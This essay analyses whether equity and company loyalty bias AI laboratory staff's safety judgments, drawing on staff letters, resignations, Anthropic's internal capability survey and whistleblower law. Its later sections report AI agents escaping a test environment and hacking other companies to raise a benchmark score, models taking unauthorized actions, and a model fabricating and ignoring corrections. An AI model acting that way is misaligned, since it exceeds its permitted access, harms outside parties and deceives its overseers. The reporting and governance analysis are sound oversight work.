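Someone who owns no shares in a company can still be partial to it. Fore reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned no equity in the company and received a salary of about $76,000 in 2024. He had other reasons to want it to succeed.

### The letter of November 2023

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. The employees accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

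The employees also had money at risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of legal developments in AI, reports that outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead, closing in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. That is an increase of 176%, not the nearly 300% given in the chapter. If no new shares were issued in between, $1 million of stock at the old valuation would have become worth about $2.8 million.

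An employee might have signed for any of several reasons. Someone who identified with OpenAI would want to save it from collapse. Someone who cared mainly about the mission might think that Altman's team was best placed to pursue it, or that a company without staff could not. An employee who cared only about money would want the share sale to proceed, and someone with no strong feelings might sign because everyone around her had.

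Suppose an outsider thinks an employee is equally likely to be acting mainly from loyalty or mainly for money. If 95% of loyal employees and 90% of those motivated by money would sign, her signature raises the probability of loyalty from 50% to only 51%. Seven hundred signatures don't help much more, because the outsider still can't tell how many people had each motive.

Signing also carried fairly little risk, because Microsoft had assured positions for all OpenAI employees. The threat worked, so nobody had to leave. Those who left would probably have lost most of the value of their OpenAI shares, and accepting that loss would have been better evidence of loyalty than signing.

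If new hires with almost no stock had signed as readily as colleagues who expected millions from the sale, money alone would be an unlikely explanation. But so few people declined to sign that comparing the two groups would be imprecise, and new hires might have felt more pressure to agree with their colleagues. It would help to know what employees said privately before they knew the letter was succeeding.

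### Whether staff equity can pull a laboratory from its purpose

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter uses the letter to support a broader argument, which starts from "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for public companies' tendency to abandon social commitments. For example, a buyer might offer to take over a clean company, planning to make more money by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may still accept the offer, since her few votes won't decide the outcome. Directors who fear a takeover may therefore have the company start polluting under their own management.

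OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by protecting their boards from shareholders. According to the chapter, they then created a more dangerous group, which it calls "superstakeholders", by giving equity to employees and to technology companies that supply computing power. Equity gives these groups a reason to want profit, and the company can't operate without them. Engineers can stop the work by leaving together, whereas an ordinary shareholder can vote or sell. On this account, OpenAI's board could ignore its investors, but not Microsoft or the company's own staff.

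The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. It also says that equity makes employees favor riskier and more profitable strategies than a salary would. This may not be true of employees with most of their wealth in one company. Suppose an employee's shares would be worth $5 million under a cautious strategy, while a bolder one offers a 60% chance of $10 million and a 40% chance of nothing. The bolder strategy is worth $6 million on average, so an investor with shares in a hundred such companies should prefer it, but many employees would rather have the certain $5 million.

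This reply has limited force because owning shares makes an employee cautious only about dangers to the company. If a product could harm the public without much damage to the share price, her holding, however large, gives her no reason to object.

A stronger reply is that employees could use the same power to protect the mission. If a board decided to release a dangerous model for profit, staff who had joined to make AI safe could threaten to resign, and the company would need them as much as OpenAI did in 2023. Taking away their equity would not give them this power, and the mission would have fewer defenders if they lost it. The chapter's argument therefore depends on whether employees would put the share price or the mission first when the two conflict. The 2023 letter can't settle this, since many employees evidently believed that reinstating Altman served both.

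Anthropic has since given employees other than the founders a special class of stock that carries votes on certain limited matters but no right to profits. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, employees with large financial stakes in the company could help overrule trustees who were chosen because they have none. They could also correct trustees who had lost sight of the mission.

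The chapter considers paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it would control people's pay, so the chapter favors having an outside party judge it. It also notes that shares typically vest within a few years, while some dangers from AI might take decades to appear. Such a scheme would also reward employees for not reporting accidents, which could make their testimony less reliable.

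Another possibility is to replace some stock with cash, so that employees depend less on the share price. The chapter explains that startups use equity because they can't afford high salaries and banks are reluctant to lend to them, but that no longer describes Anthropic or OpenAI well. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, and OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion at the end of September 2026. Both have large commitments to buy computing power, but they could probably afford to pay more in cash. Employees might object after watching colleagues become rich from stock.

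### Measuring attachment at a laboratory

The identification studies discussed so far surveyed auditors, construction workers, sales staff and many others, but not the staff of an AI laboratory. The mission, the hiring and the pledges make strong identification plausible, but they don't measure it. An employee's decision to stay at the company or keep its shares doesn't measure it either, since she may do so because she expects the share price to rise.

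An employee who takes criticism of Anthropic personally may identify with the company, the wider effort to make AI safe, or her immediate team, and these attachments could lead her to respond differently to the same misconduct. A survey using the six-item scale should therefore add separate questions about each, and someone outside the company should collect the answers.

Anthropic would also be a good place to compare employees hired just before and just after a jump in the share price. Investors paid more than twice as much per share in May 2026 as in February. If the company used that price to set the size of new grants, the earlier recruits received more than twice as much stock as the later ones. The comparison would mislead if the increase also attracted a different kind of recruit.

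## Testing the prediction against what AI laboratory staff say and do

Some AI laboratory staff say AI could kill everyone, whereas they would tend to call it safe if attachment to an employer simply lowered people's estimates of danger. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

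These statements don't show that the staff are unbiased, because concern about AI is part of what Anthropic says it stands for. An employee who identifies with the company may think AI is extremely dangerous and conclude that the world is lucky to have Anthropic. Her loyalty would then affect how she compares Anthropic with OpenAI, but might not affect how dangerous she thinks AI is.

### Rating one's own laboratory against its rivals

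Testing the prediction requires three ratings from each employee: how dangerous AI is in general, how dangerous her own laboratory's work is, and how dangerous its rivals' work is. Her own-firm gap is her rating of the rivals minus her rating of her own laboratory. If identification biases people as described, employees who identify more strongly should report a larger gap than colleagues at the same laboratory, even if they consider AI just as dangerous. The table shows invented average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

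| | AI in general | Own laboratory | Rivals | Own-firm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak identification | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong identification | 8 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The gap between the risk employees see in AI in general and the risk they see in their own laboratory is 2 points larger among the loyal employees. A journalist who asked only about AI in general would miss this and conclude that the loyal employees were the more critical group. The laboratory may be safer than its rivals, but that alone can't explain why two groups of its staff disagree about how much safer it is.

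The loyal group could still be right. Someone who left a rival because of its safety record would have good reason both to identify with her new employer and to rate the old one as dangerous. Safety researchers may also identify more strongly than salespeople and know more about what rivals do. The best comparison would therefore be between people with similar jobs and careers. It would also help to ask staff at several laboratories to rank them all, because if the staff of three laboratories each put their own first, at least two groups are wrong.

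The gap matters because it supports a common argument for working at a laboratory that one considers dangerous. Jacob Coxon described this argument when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He said Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are racing to get there first because they believe no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks likewise gave fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason companies keep building.

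Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the gap. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first and 20% if a rival does. By competing, Anthropic raises its own chance of being first by 20 percentage points, but the faster race adds 2 points to the risk whoever wins. The effect of competing on the total risk is

*change in risk = risk added by the race − (increase in Anthropic's chance of being first × gap)*

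With a gap of 10 points, competing changes the risk by 2 − (0.2 × 10), or zero. With a gap of 15 points, competing lowers the risk by 1 point, and with a gap of 5 points it raises the risk by 1 point. The overall level of danger makes no difference, since risks of 30% and 40% would give the same answer as risks of 10% and 20%. An employee could be right about how dangerous AI is and still draw the wrong conclusion about her employer if she thinks its rivals are slightly worse than they are.

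Coxon's comments come close to a direct comparison, since he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said neither was acting responsibly, but that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. In an interview reported by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He also said there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI", which could help justify pressing ahead. If he is right, some of his former colleagues overestimate the difference between the companies. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and what he saw as paranoia may have been a fair judgment of OpenAI.

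Hubinger's statement also fits the prediction. He wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He rates the danger as high and views his employer's effort favorably, though he could be right about both. According to TechSpot, he considers the risk from current models low, so his warning was mainly about future systems, not the products Anthropic sells.

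Marks's remark about seniority can be reconciled with the survey of California hospitals, where senior managers reported fewer safety problems than front-line staff. The managers were describing their own hospitals, while Marks was describing concern about AI. Senior staff at a laboratory could worry more than their juniors about AI but less about their employer.

### Surveys of laboratory staff and outsiders

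Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts about 50 safety and governance practices for laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. On average, the 25 respondents from laboratories agreed with the practices significantly more than the 13 from universities or the 13 from civil society groups.

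This is the opposite of what one would expect if laboratory staff mainly wanted to protect their employers from new obligations. But it shows little about the own-firm gap, because employees could agree with all 50 practices whether they think their laboratory already follows all of them or none. The respondents were also specialists in safety and governance, who may see their own companies differently from the engineers who build the models. With groups this small, a difference had to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed smaller ones.

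In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI. Nolan points out that Hubinger's estimate is close to the higher figure. However, Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade, while the survey question had no deadline, so he is probably more worried than the typical respondent was. That would be consistent with worried people choosing to work on alignment, but it isn't evidence of how they see their employers.

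Either survey would have been much more useful here if respondents had also estimated the chance of a catastrophe if their own laboratory led the field, and the chance if its closest rival did. Academics could have answered the same questions about the same two laboratories, to check whether staff favored their own.

### Letters from staff

Laboratory staff have also signed several public letters about AI. A letter is good evidence against the idea that loyalty keeps staff silent if it criticizes the signers' own employer and they risk something by signing. A letter that the employer endorses is weaker evidence, because a loyal employee has a reason to sign it.

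*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, had 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Neither OpenAI nor Google endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. The letter was addressed to the whole industry, but readers would easily have connected it to OpenAI, which had withdrawn its own non-criticism terms weeks earlier.

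All four of the letter's signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had left, had refused to promise not to criticize the company and was prepared to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth as a result. His refusal is better evidence of sincerity than his signature, because OpenAI had dropped the threat to his equity by the time the letter appeared.

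The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 had far more support. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building advanced AI models, and Nolan later put the number at more than 1,300. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress.

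Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The letter blamed competition for the pressure on every company and did not single any out. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it, and Mowshowitz quotes their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The next table gives figures from the same post. Andrew Trask compiled them on the evening of the launch, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

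| Company | Signatures | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn profiles are a rough guide to staff numbers, and some of Google's signatories worked outside its AI laboratory. Even so, the share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may be more worried about AI, or better informed about the letter. But a loyal Anthropic employee might also have signed after seeing her chief executive's name, so the higher share isn't evidence that Anthropic's staff are more independent of their employer.

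Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all signed. Within six weeks, Coxon had resigned and said Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, while Hubinger said it was trying its best. We can evidently infer very little from a signature about what someone thinks of their own employer.

Some signatories added comments, which are more revealing. A GitHub user copied the list and all 70 comments on the day of the launch (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Only one commenter, Swante Scholz of Google, explicitly worried that "my company" was making a catastrophe more likely. Others criticized the race, the incentives or the laboratories as a group. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. She attributed this to "the AI industry", although her own employer is doing it too.

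Loyalty could lead people to blame their industry for what their own company does, but the letter was about pressures that all the companies share, so people commenting on it would naturally discuss those pressures. If competition is the problem, blaming a single employer would also be inaccurate. None of the commenters ranked their own laboratory above its rivals, so the comments provide no direct evidence of an own-firm gap in either direction.

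On the first day, 267 signatories, or 24%, were anonymous, even though senior figures at their companies supported the letter. Their anonymity may reflect how freely they feel able to speak. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers or trouble with a future employer. Researchers could ask them why in a confidential survey, which could also include the roughly 90% of Anthropic's staff who had not signed.

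Another letter did urge the signers' own employers to act. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

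These employees were asking their companies to keep to the same limits as a competitor. That counts against a simple version of the prediction, in which staff always see their own laboratory as the responsible one. The employees could still be biased in their company's favor overall, because someone may think her company is right about safety in general but wrong about military contracts. The signers may also have objected because they identified strongly with their employers, as Packer's normative conflict model would predict.

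### What a resignation shows

People usually give up more by resigning than by signing a statement. Mills reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. If his grant was worth $3 million and vested evenly over four years, staying those two months would have given him the first six months' worth, or $375,000. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), so he was not criticizing Anthropic to impress a competitor.

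He still owned equity in OpenAI but criticized it at least as harshly as he did Anthropic. Self-interest therefore probably doesn't explain what he said, although public attention can also be a reward. Giving up money shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. He may also have felt little attachment to Anthropic after four months, in which case his departure shows little about whether strongly attached employees would speak out.

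As Stanciuc explains, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding on their own whether to build such systems. Someone could accept that Anthropic is the safest laboratory and still agree with both points.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. They may disagree about how much worse Anthropic's rivals are, or about whether one researcher can do more good inside the company than outside it. Hubinger's ties to Anthropic or his equity may also have influenced him, but staying doesn't show that, since anyone who thinks the rivals are much worse could reasonably stay. An outsider could learn more by asking both men to estimate the risk if OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, reached superintelligence first.

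Employees who stay may suffer less for speaking out than one would expect. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that, weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to be listed, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. A warning that a product could end humanity implies that the product is very powerful, and some investors may find that attractive. Admitting that the company has no plan for controlling it seems less likely to help. Coxon said the warnings were not marketing, and that many executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than they did to the press. If so, outsiders who rely on public statements will underestimate how worried the staff are.

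Other researchers had resigned or spoken out before Coxon. Mills notes that some left Google over safety, but after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested. They lost less by leaving, and they may still own shares that their criticism could devalue. Resignations are also a skewed measure of opinion inside a company, because employees who stay rarely announce it. Many others could have considered the same arguments as Coxon and rejected them, or accepted them and stayed for the money.

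### When a staff survey helps decide whether a model is dangerous

Laboratories also use their employees' judgments in formal safety decisions. They publish system cards, which describe what a new model can do and how the laboratory tested it. Anthropic has promised stronger precautions once a model crosses certain capability thresholds, one of which is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

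Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a section on an internal survey of staff who used the model. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, the staff survey became the main evidence, because the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, either already or after three months of improvements to the tools and software around it.

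Five of the 16 at first said that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that none of the 16 believed it. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

| Answer | At first | After Anthropic's follow-up |
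|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (less than a 50% chance) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic questioned the five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as saying that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but found no reason to think that anyone had strongly pressured the employees.

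Checking only one side's answers can bias a survey even when nobody is pressured to change their answer. Suppose 8 of 16 employees believe a model has crossed the threshold and 8 do not, but two people in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. The survey still records the correct totals, 8 on each side, because the errors cancel out. If the company then contacts only those who answered yes, the two who were mistaken switch to no, leaving 6 yes and 10 no. The survey now understates how many employees think the model has crossed the threshold.

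METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%", so if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have been counted as not believing it. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic needed to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, not just judge it unlikely.

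The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Employees could see from its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead employees to understate what the model could do. In an earlier post by Mowshowitz, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of groupthink and of professional and social pressure.

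Identification and equity could bias such answers in either direction. An employee who wants the company to release its model on time, or whose shares would lose value if it didn't, has a reason to say that the model falls short. But she may also be proud of the model, and investors might pay more for a company whose AI can replace researchers. Someone who identifies with Anthropic's mission might exaggerate the model's abilities out of caution, while someone who identifies with her profession might play them down because she dislikes the idea that software could do a colleague's job.

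Which of these is strongest probably depends on what employees think their answers will be used for. The survey's stated purpose was to inform a safety decision, so the reasons for a low rating matter more than they would in a marketing survey. Anthropic could test this by telling a random half of the staff that their answers would inform product development and the other half that their answers would help decide on safeguards. If the safeguards group rated the same model as less capable, the stated purpose would have caused the difference.

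The motive to rate Opus 4.6 too low may have been fairly weak. Anthropic's rules required a model that crossed this threshold to have a certain standard of security, and required the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic already planned to release Opus 4.6 under safeguards that met this security standard, so much of the extra work would have been the written case. Anthropic also admitted that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold and said that a model would probably cross it soon, which a company determined to reassure people would be unlikely to say.

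Ordinary error may matter as much as bias. The 16 employees estimated that the model had increased their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%. Their jobs no doubt differed, but some of these estimates were probably far off. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were actually about 19% slower. Employees who made the same kind of error would overestimate a model, which could partly offset a tendency to play down its abilities out of loyalty.

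METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think the survey and Anthropic's other published evidence were enough to show this. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR was not fully independent either, because its nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic allowed the critical review to appear without redactions.

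Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples of the model falling short of human researchers, including by fabricating and ignoring corrections. Outsiders can examine and dispute these examples much more easily than they can a vote of 16 colleagues. But Anthropic's employees choose the examples and could pick ones that make the model look less capable than it usually is.

### Whether the incidents of July 2026 changed what staff say

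In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its models had taken unauthorized actions during tests. These incidents gave employees new evidence about their own companies, and the employees' reactions may show whether attachment to an employer affects how people respond to bad news about it.

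Some people did change their tone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had favored rapid progress, now said that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that companies might have to pace AI development. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than the company had thought.

But similar warnings were common well before July. Axios (2026) reported in February that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were raising the alarm, and that some had quit in protest. The year before, Anthropic's chief executive had put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. The July letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but its organizers had probably started collecting the more than a thousand signatures from staff at rival companies before the disclosure. Of the 70 people who commented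 on the letter, only one, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned the Hugging Face attack. Several others said the pace of progress had surprised them.

The statements therefore don't show that the incidents made staff more worried. The people who spoke out in September were not a random sample of those who had been silent in June. Axios reported that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly concerned over several months, but impressions from interviews can't show how much of that concern came from the attack and how much from more capable models. Researchers would have needed to ask the same employees the same questions before and after.

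Such a survey could also have tested for the own-firm gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures at different times. A loyal employee might attribute a rival's accident to carelessness and her own company's accident to a problem that everyone faces. The three available remarks fit this pattern but are far too few to establish it. The Meta engineer named OpenAI, the OpenAI employee wrote of "recent events", and Marks, at Anthropic, referred to models "from multiple developers", which was accurate. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic's staff blaming OpenAI's management after the first disclosure and then blaming the technology after their own.

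## Obtaining more reliable accounts from employees

A regulator, board member or outside evaluator can prepare now to get better answers from laboratory staff after the next incident, most easily by improving the questions.

### Ask about events before opinions

It is better to ask employees about specific events before asking them how safe their workplace is. An employee who has just said that her laboratory is very safe may not want to mention that her team skipped a test. Answers about specific events are also easier to check against records. In the manufacturer's survey by Payne and colleagues, answers about housekeeping correlated with spills, while answers about whether the company took incidents seriously did not.

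| Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Does the laboratory take safety seriously? | In the past six months, did you see anyone skip or shorten a required safety test to meet a deadline? When? |
| How risky is our work? | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that one of our models breaks into another company's systems in the next 12 months? |
| Are we safer than our rivals? | What is that chance at each of these three rivals? How do you know? |
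| Are you loyal to the company? | The six-item identification scale, at the end |
| Do you own stock? | Are your unvested shares worth under $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, or more? And your vested shares? |

Letting people write any percentage, as METR suggested to Anthropic, avoids coarse answer options, but their estimates can still be badly wrong. To check their accuracy, a surveyor can also ask staff to predict smaller events, such as whether a certain team will log a security alert next month. If staff give 50 such events a 10% chance each and 15 happen instead of the expected 5, they are underestimating small events about threefold, though they may not misjudge disasters by the same factor.

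The identification questions should come last because they remind employees that they belong to the laboratory. Asking them a week later would be better, since employees who have just defended the laboratory may briefly feel closer to it. A random code can link the two sets of answers without using names.

Employees' answers to too many background questions can reveal who they are. If a surveyor sorts 200 staff by three bands of shareholding, five teams and four lengths of service, the 60 groups average 3.3 people each, and a manager could guess who said what. Using only two bands of shareholding and two kinds of job gives four groups that average 50 people each.

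None of the studies discussed so far tested whether these changes reduce loyalty bias. A surveyor could find out by giving each version of the questions to a random half of the staff.

### Choose who asks and who answers

Employees have less reason to fear that their manager will read their answers if someone outside the company collects them. But the office employees in Burt's study were more open with internal auditors than with external ones. An outsider may therefore be the better choice for an anonymous questionnaire, and a trusted insider for a conversation. To measure the difference, a laboratory could survey half of its staff itself and have a university give the same survey to the other half.

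Former employees should answer too, since a score can rise just because critics have left. So should contractors, many of whom hold no equity. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Contractors may therefore know a great deal about the dangers, but they also want their contracts renewed.

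It would help to compare staff who own shares with colleagues in the same job who don't. This may be impossible at Anthropic, where an estimated 96% of employees held more than $1 million in equity at the time of its listing. The remaining 4%, about 200 people, are probably newer or in different jobs. Former employees who have sold all their shares might be a better comparison.

### Remind employees of their profession

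A surveyor can also try to bring a different loyalty to mind before asking anything. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, tested this in two experiments with auditors who had no history with the client. Those who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values, agreed more with the accounting treatment it preferred. When Bauer made the auditors' professional identity more salient, so that it came to mind more readily, this difference disappeared and the auditors became more skeptical.

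The results in Bauer's (2011) doctoral thesis, where he began this research, are less tidy. Auditors with stronger professional identities did not agree less with the client, even when he had reminded them of those identities. Reminding employees of their profession may therefore be more useful than looking for the ones who care about it most. In a second experiment, where the accounting question had a clearer answer, he could not establish whether a strong client identity made any difference. Perhaps loyalty affects judgment less when the facts are plain, which would be another reason to ask employees about events.

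Burt and Libby (2021) reported in *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments* that the same kind of reminder affects internal auditors, who judge their own employer. Their experiment may be the one Burt described in 2014, so it may not be independent support.

A surveyor could ask AI researchers to read a short statement of scientists' duties to the public. Nobody has shown that such a reminder works on AI researchers, most of whom have no licensing body or binding code like an auditor's. The reminder might also replace one bias with another, as the code of ethics may have done for the internal auditors in Burt's experiment. The surveyor should therefore give the statement to a random half of the staff and publish the results for both halves.

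### Reduce what a disclosure would cost

Reminders don't change what an employee would lose by speaking. The earlier example described an engineer with $4 million in vested shares and $2 million in unvested shares, who expected disclosure to cut the share price by 10% and carry a 50% chance of dismissal. The next table shows how five measures would change her expected cost of speaking, depending on whether the news might come out even if she said nothing.

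| Measure | Cost if nobody else would find out | Cost if there is a 60% chance the news comes out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $1.14 million |
| Recusal: someone without a stake judges the hazard | $1.5 million | $1.14 million |
| She sells her vested shares in advance | $1.1 million | $0.98 million |
| A blind trust holds her vested shares | $1.1 to $1.5 million | $0.98 to $1.14 million |
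| Delayed payment: the company holds back $2 million of her vested shares | $1.5 million | $0.06 million |
| She keeps her unvested shares even if the company fires her | $0.6 million | $0.24 million |

Recusal can make a formal safety decision more impartial, but it doesn't help when an engineer finds a hazard by accident. It also deprives the company of judgment from the people who know most. Anthropic, for example, would have almost nobody left to ask if it excluded everyone with more than $1 million in equity.

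Selling vested shares removes an employee's financial stake in them but could be very expensive. Someone who had to sell $1 million of Anthropic stock at the March 2025 price would have missed a gain of about $13.8 million, before tax, by the time of the listing. If only one laboratory required its staff to sell, it would struggle to recruit.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the shares and doesn't tell the owner what the trust holds. But she knows what she put in, so she will worry about the price until she thinks the trustee has sold. She also pays fees and, if the trustee sells, misses the same gains.

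In the table's example of delayed payment, the company keeps $2 million of her vested shares for several years and cancels them if it turns out that she hid a hazard. With a 60% chance of discovery, staying silent would cost her an extra $1.08 million on average, which nearly offsets the cost of speaking. Delayed payment has no effect if she is sure that nobody will find out. Recruits would also dislike waiting years for pay that the company could cancel, and the company would need someone impartial to decide what an employee had known.

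Letting her keep her unvested shares removes the largest part of the cost without making her sell anything, and the company pays only if it dismisses someone who has made a disclosure. If she also sold her vested shares in advance, her expected cost would fall to $0.2 million. The main danger is that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could gain $2 million by alleging a hazard. An outside reviewer could limit this abuse by checking whether the employee had reasonable grounds for the claim.

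Surviving equity therefore looks like the best measure to try first, but that judgment is based on arithmetic. Experiments on pay and whistleblowing have had conflicting results, and none tested these measures on laboratory staff. The measures also would not make a devoted employee less attached to her laboratory.

### Legal protection for AI staff

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk when he refused OpenAI's exit terms, and that the law did little for him in 2024. Most American whistleblower laws that cover private companies protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal.

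California has since passed SB 53, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force from January 1, 2026. The table compares its text, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with that of a federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
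| Which dangers count | Those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | A "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, if the response to it is inadequate |
| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate |

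An engineer who reasonably believes that a model could kill 30 people would have a stronger claim to protection under the federal bill than under SB 53. SB 53 also covers only certain kinds of catastrophe, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping human control. But LawAI points out that California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, whatever her job, and SB 53 makes it illegal for large AI developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risks. An employee who knows that her company's published safety claims are false can therefore report that to the authorities.

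Once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 makes the company prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

According to LawAI, the state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large laboratory, although an employee can also sue for damages. The federal bill would add reinstatement and double back pay, but it doesn't mention equity, so a court might have to decide whether the engineer could recover her forfeited shares.

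SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. From 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymized information each year about staff reports made under the law. This could help outsiders interpret employees' silence, because they would know whether anybody had complained to the state.

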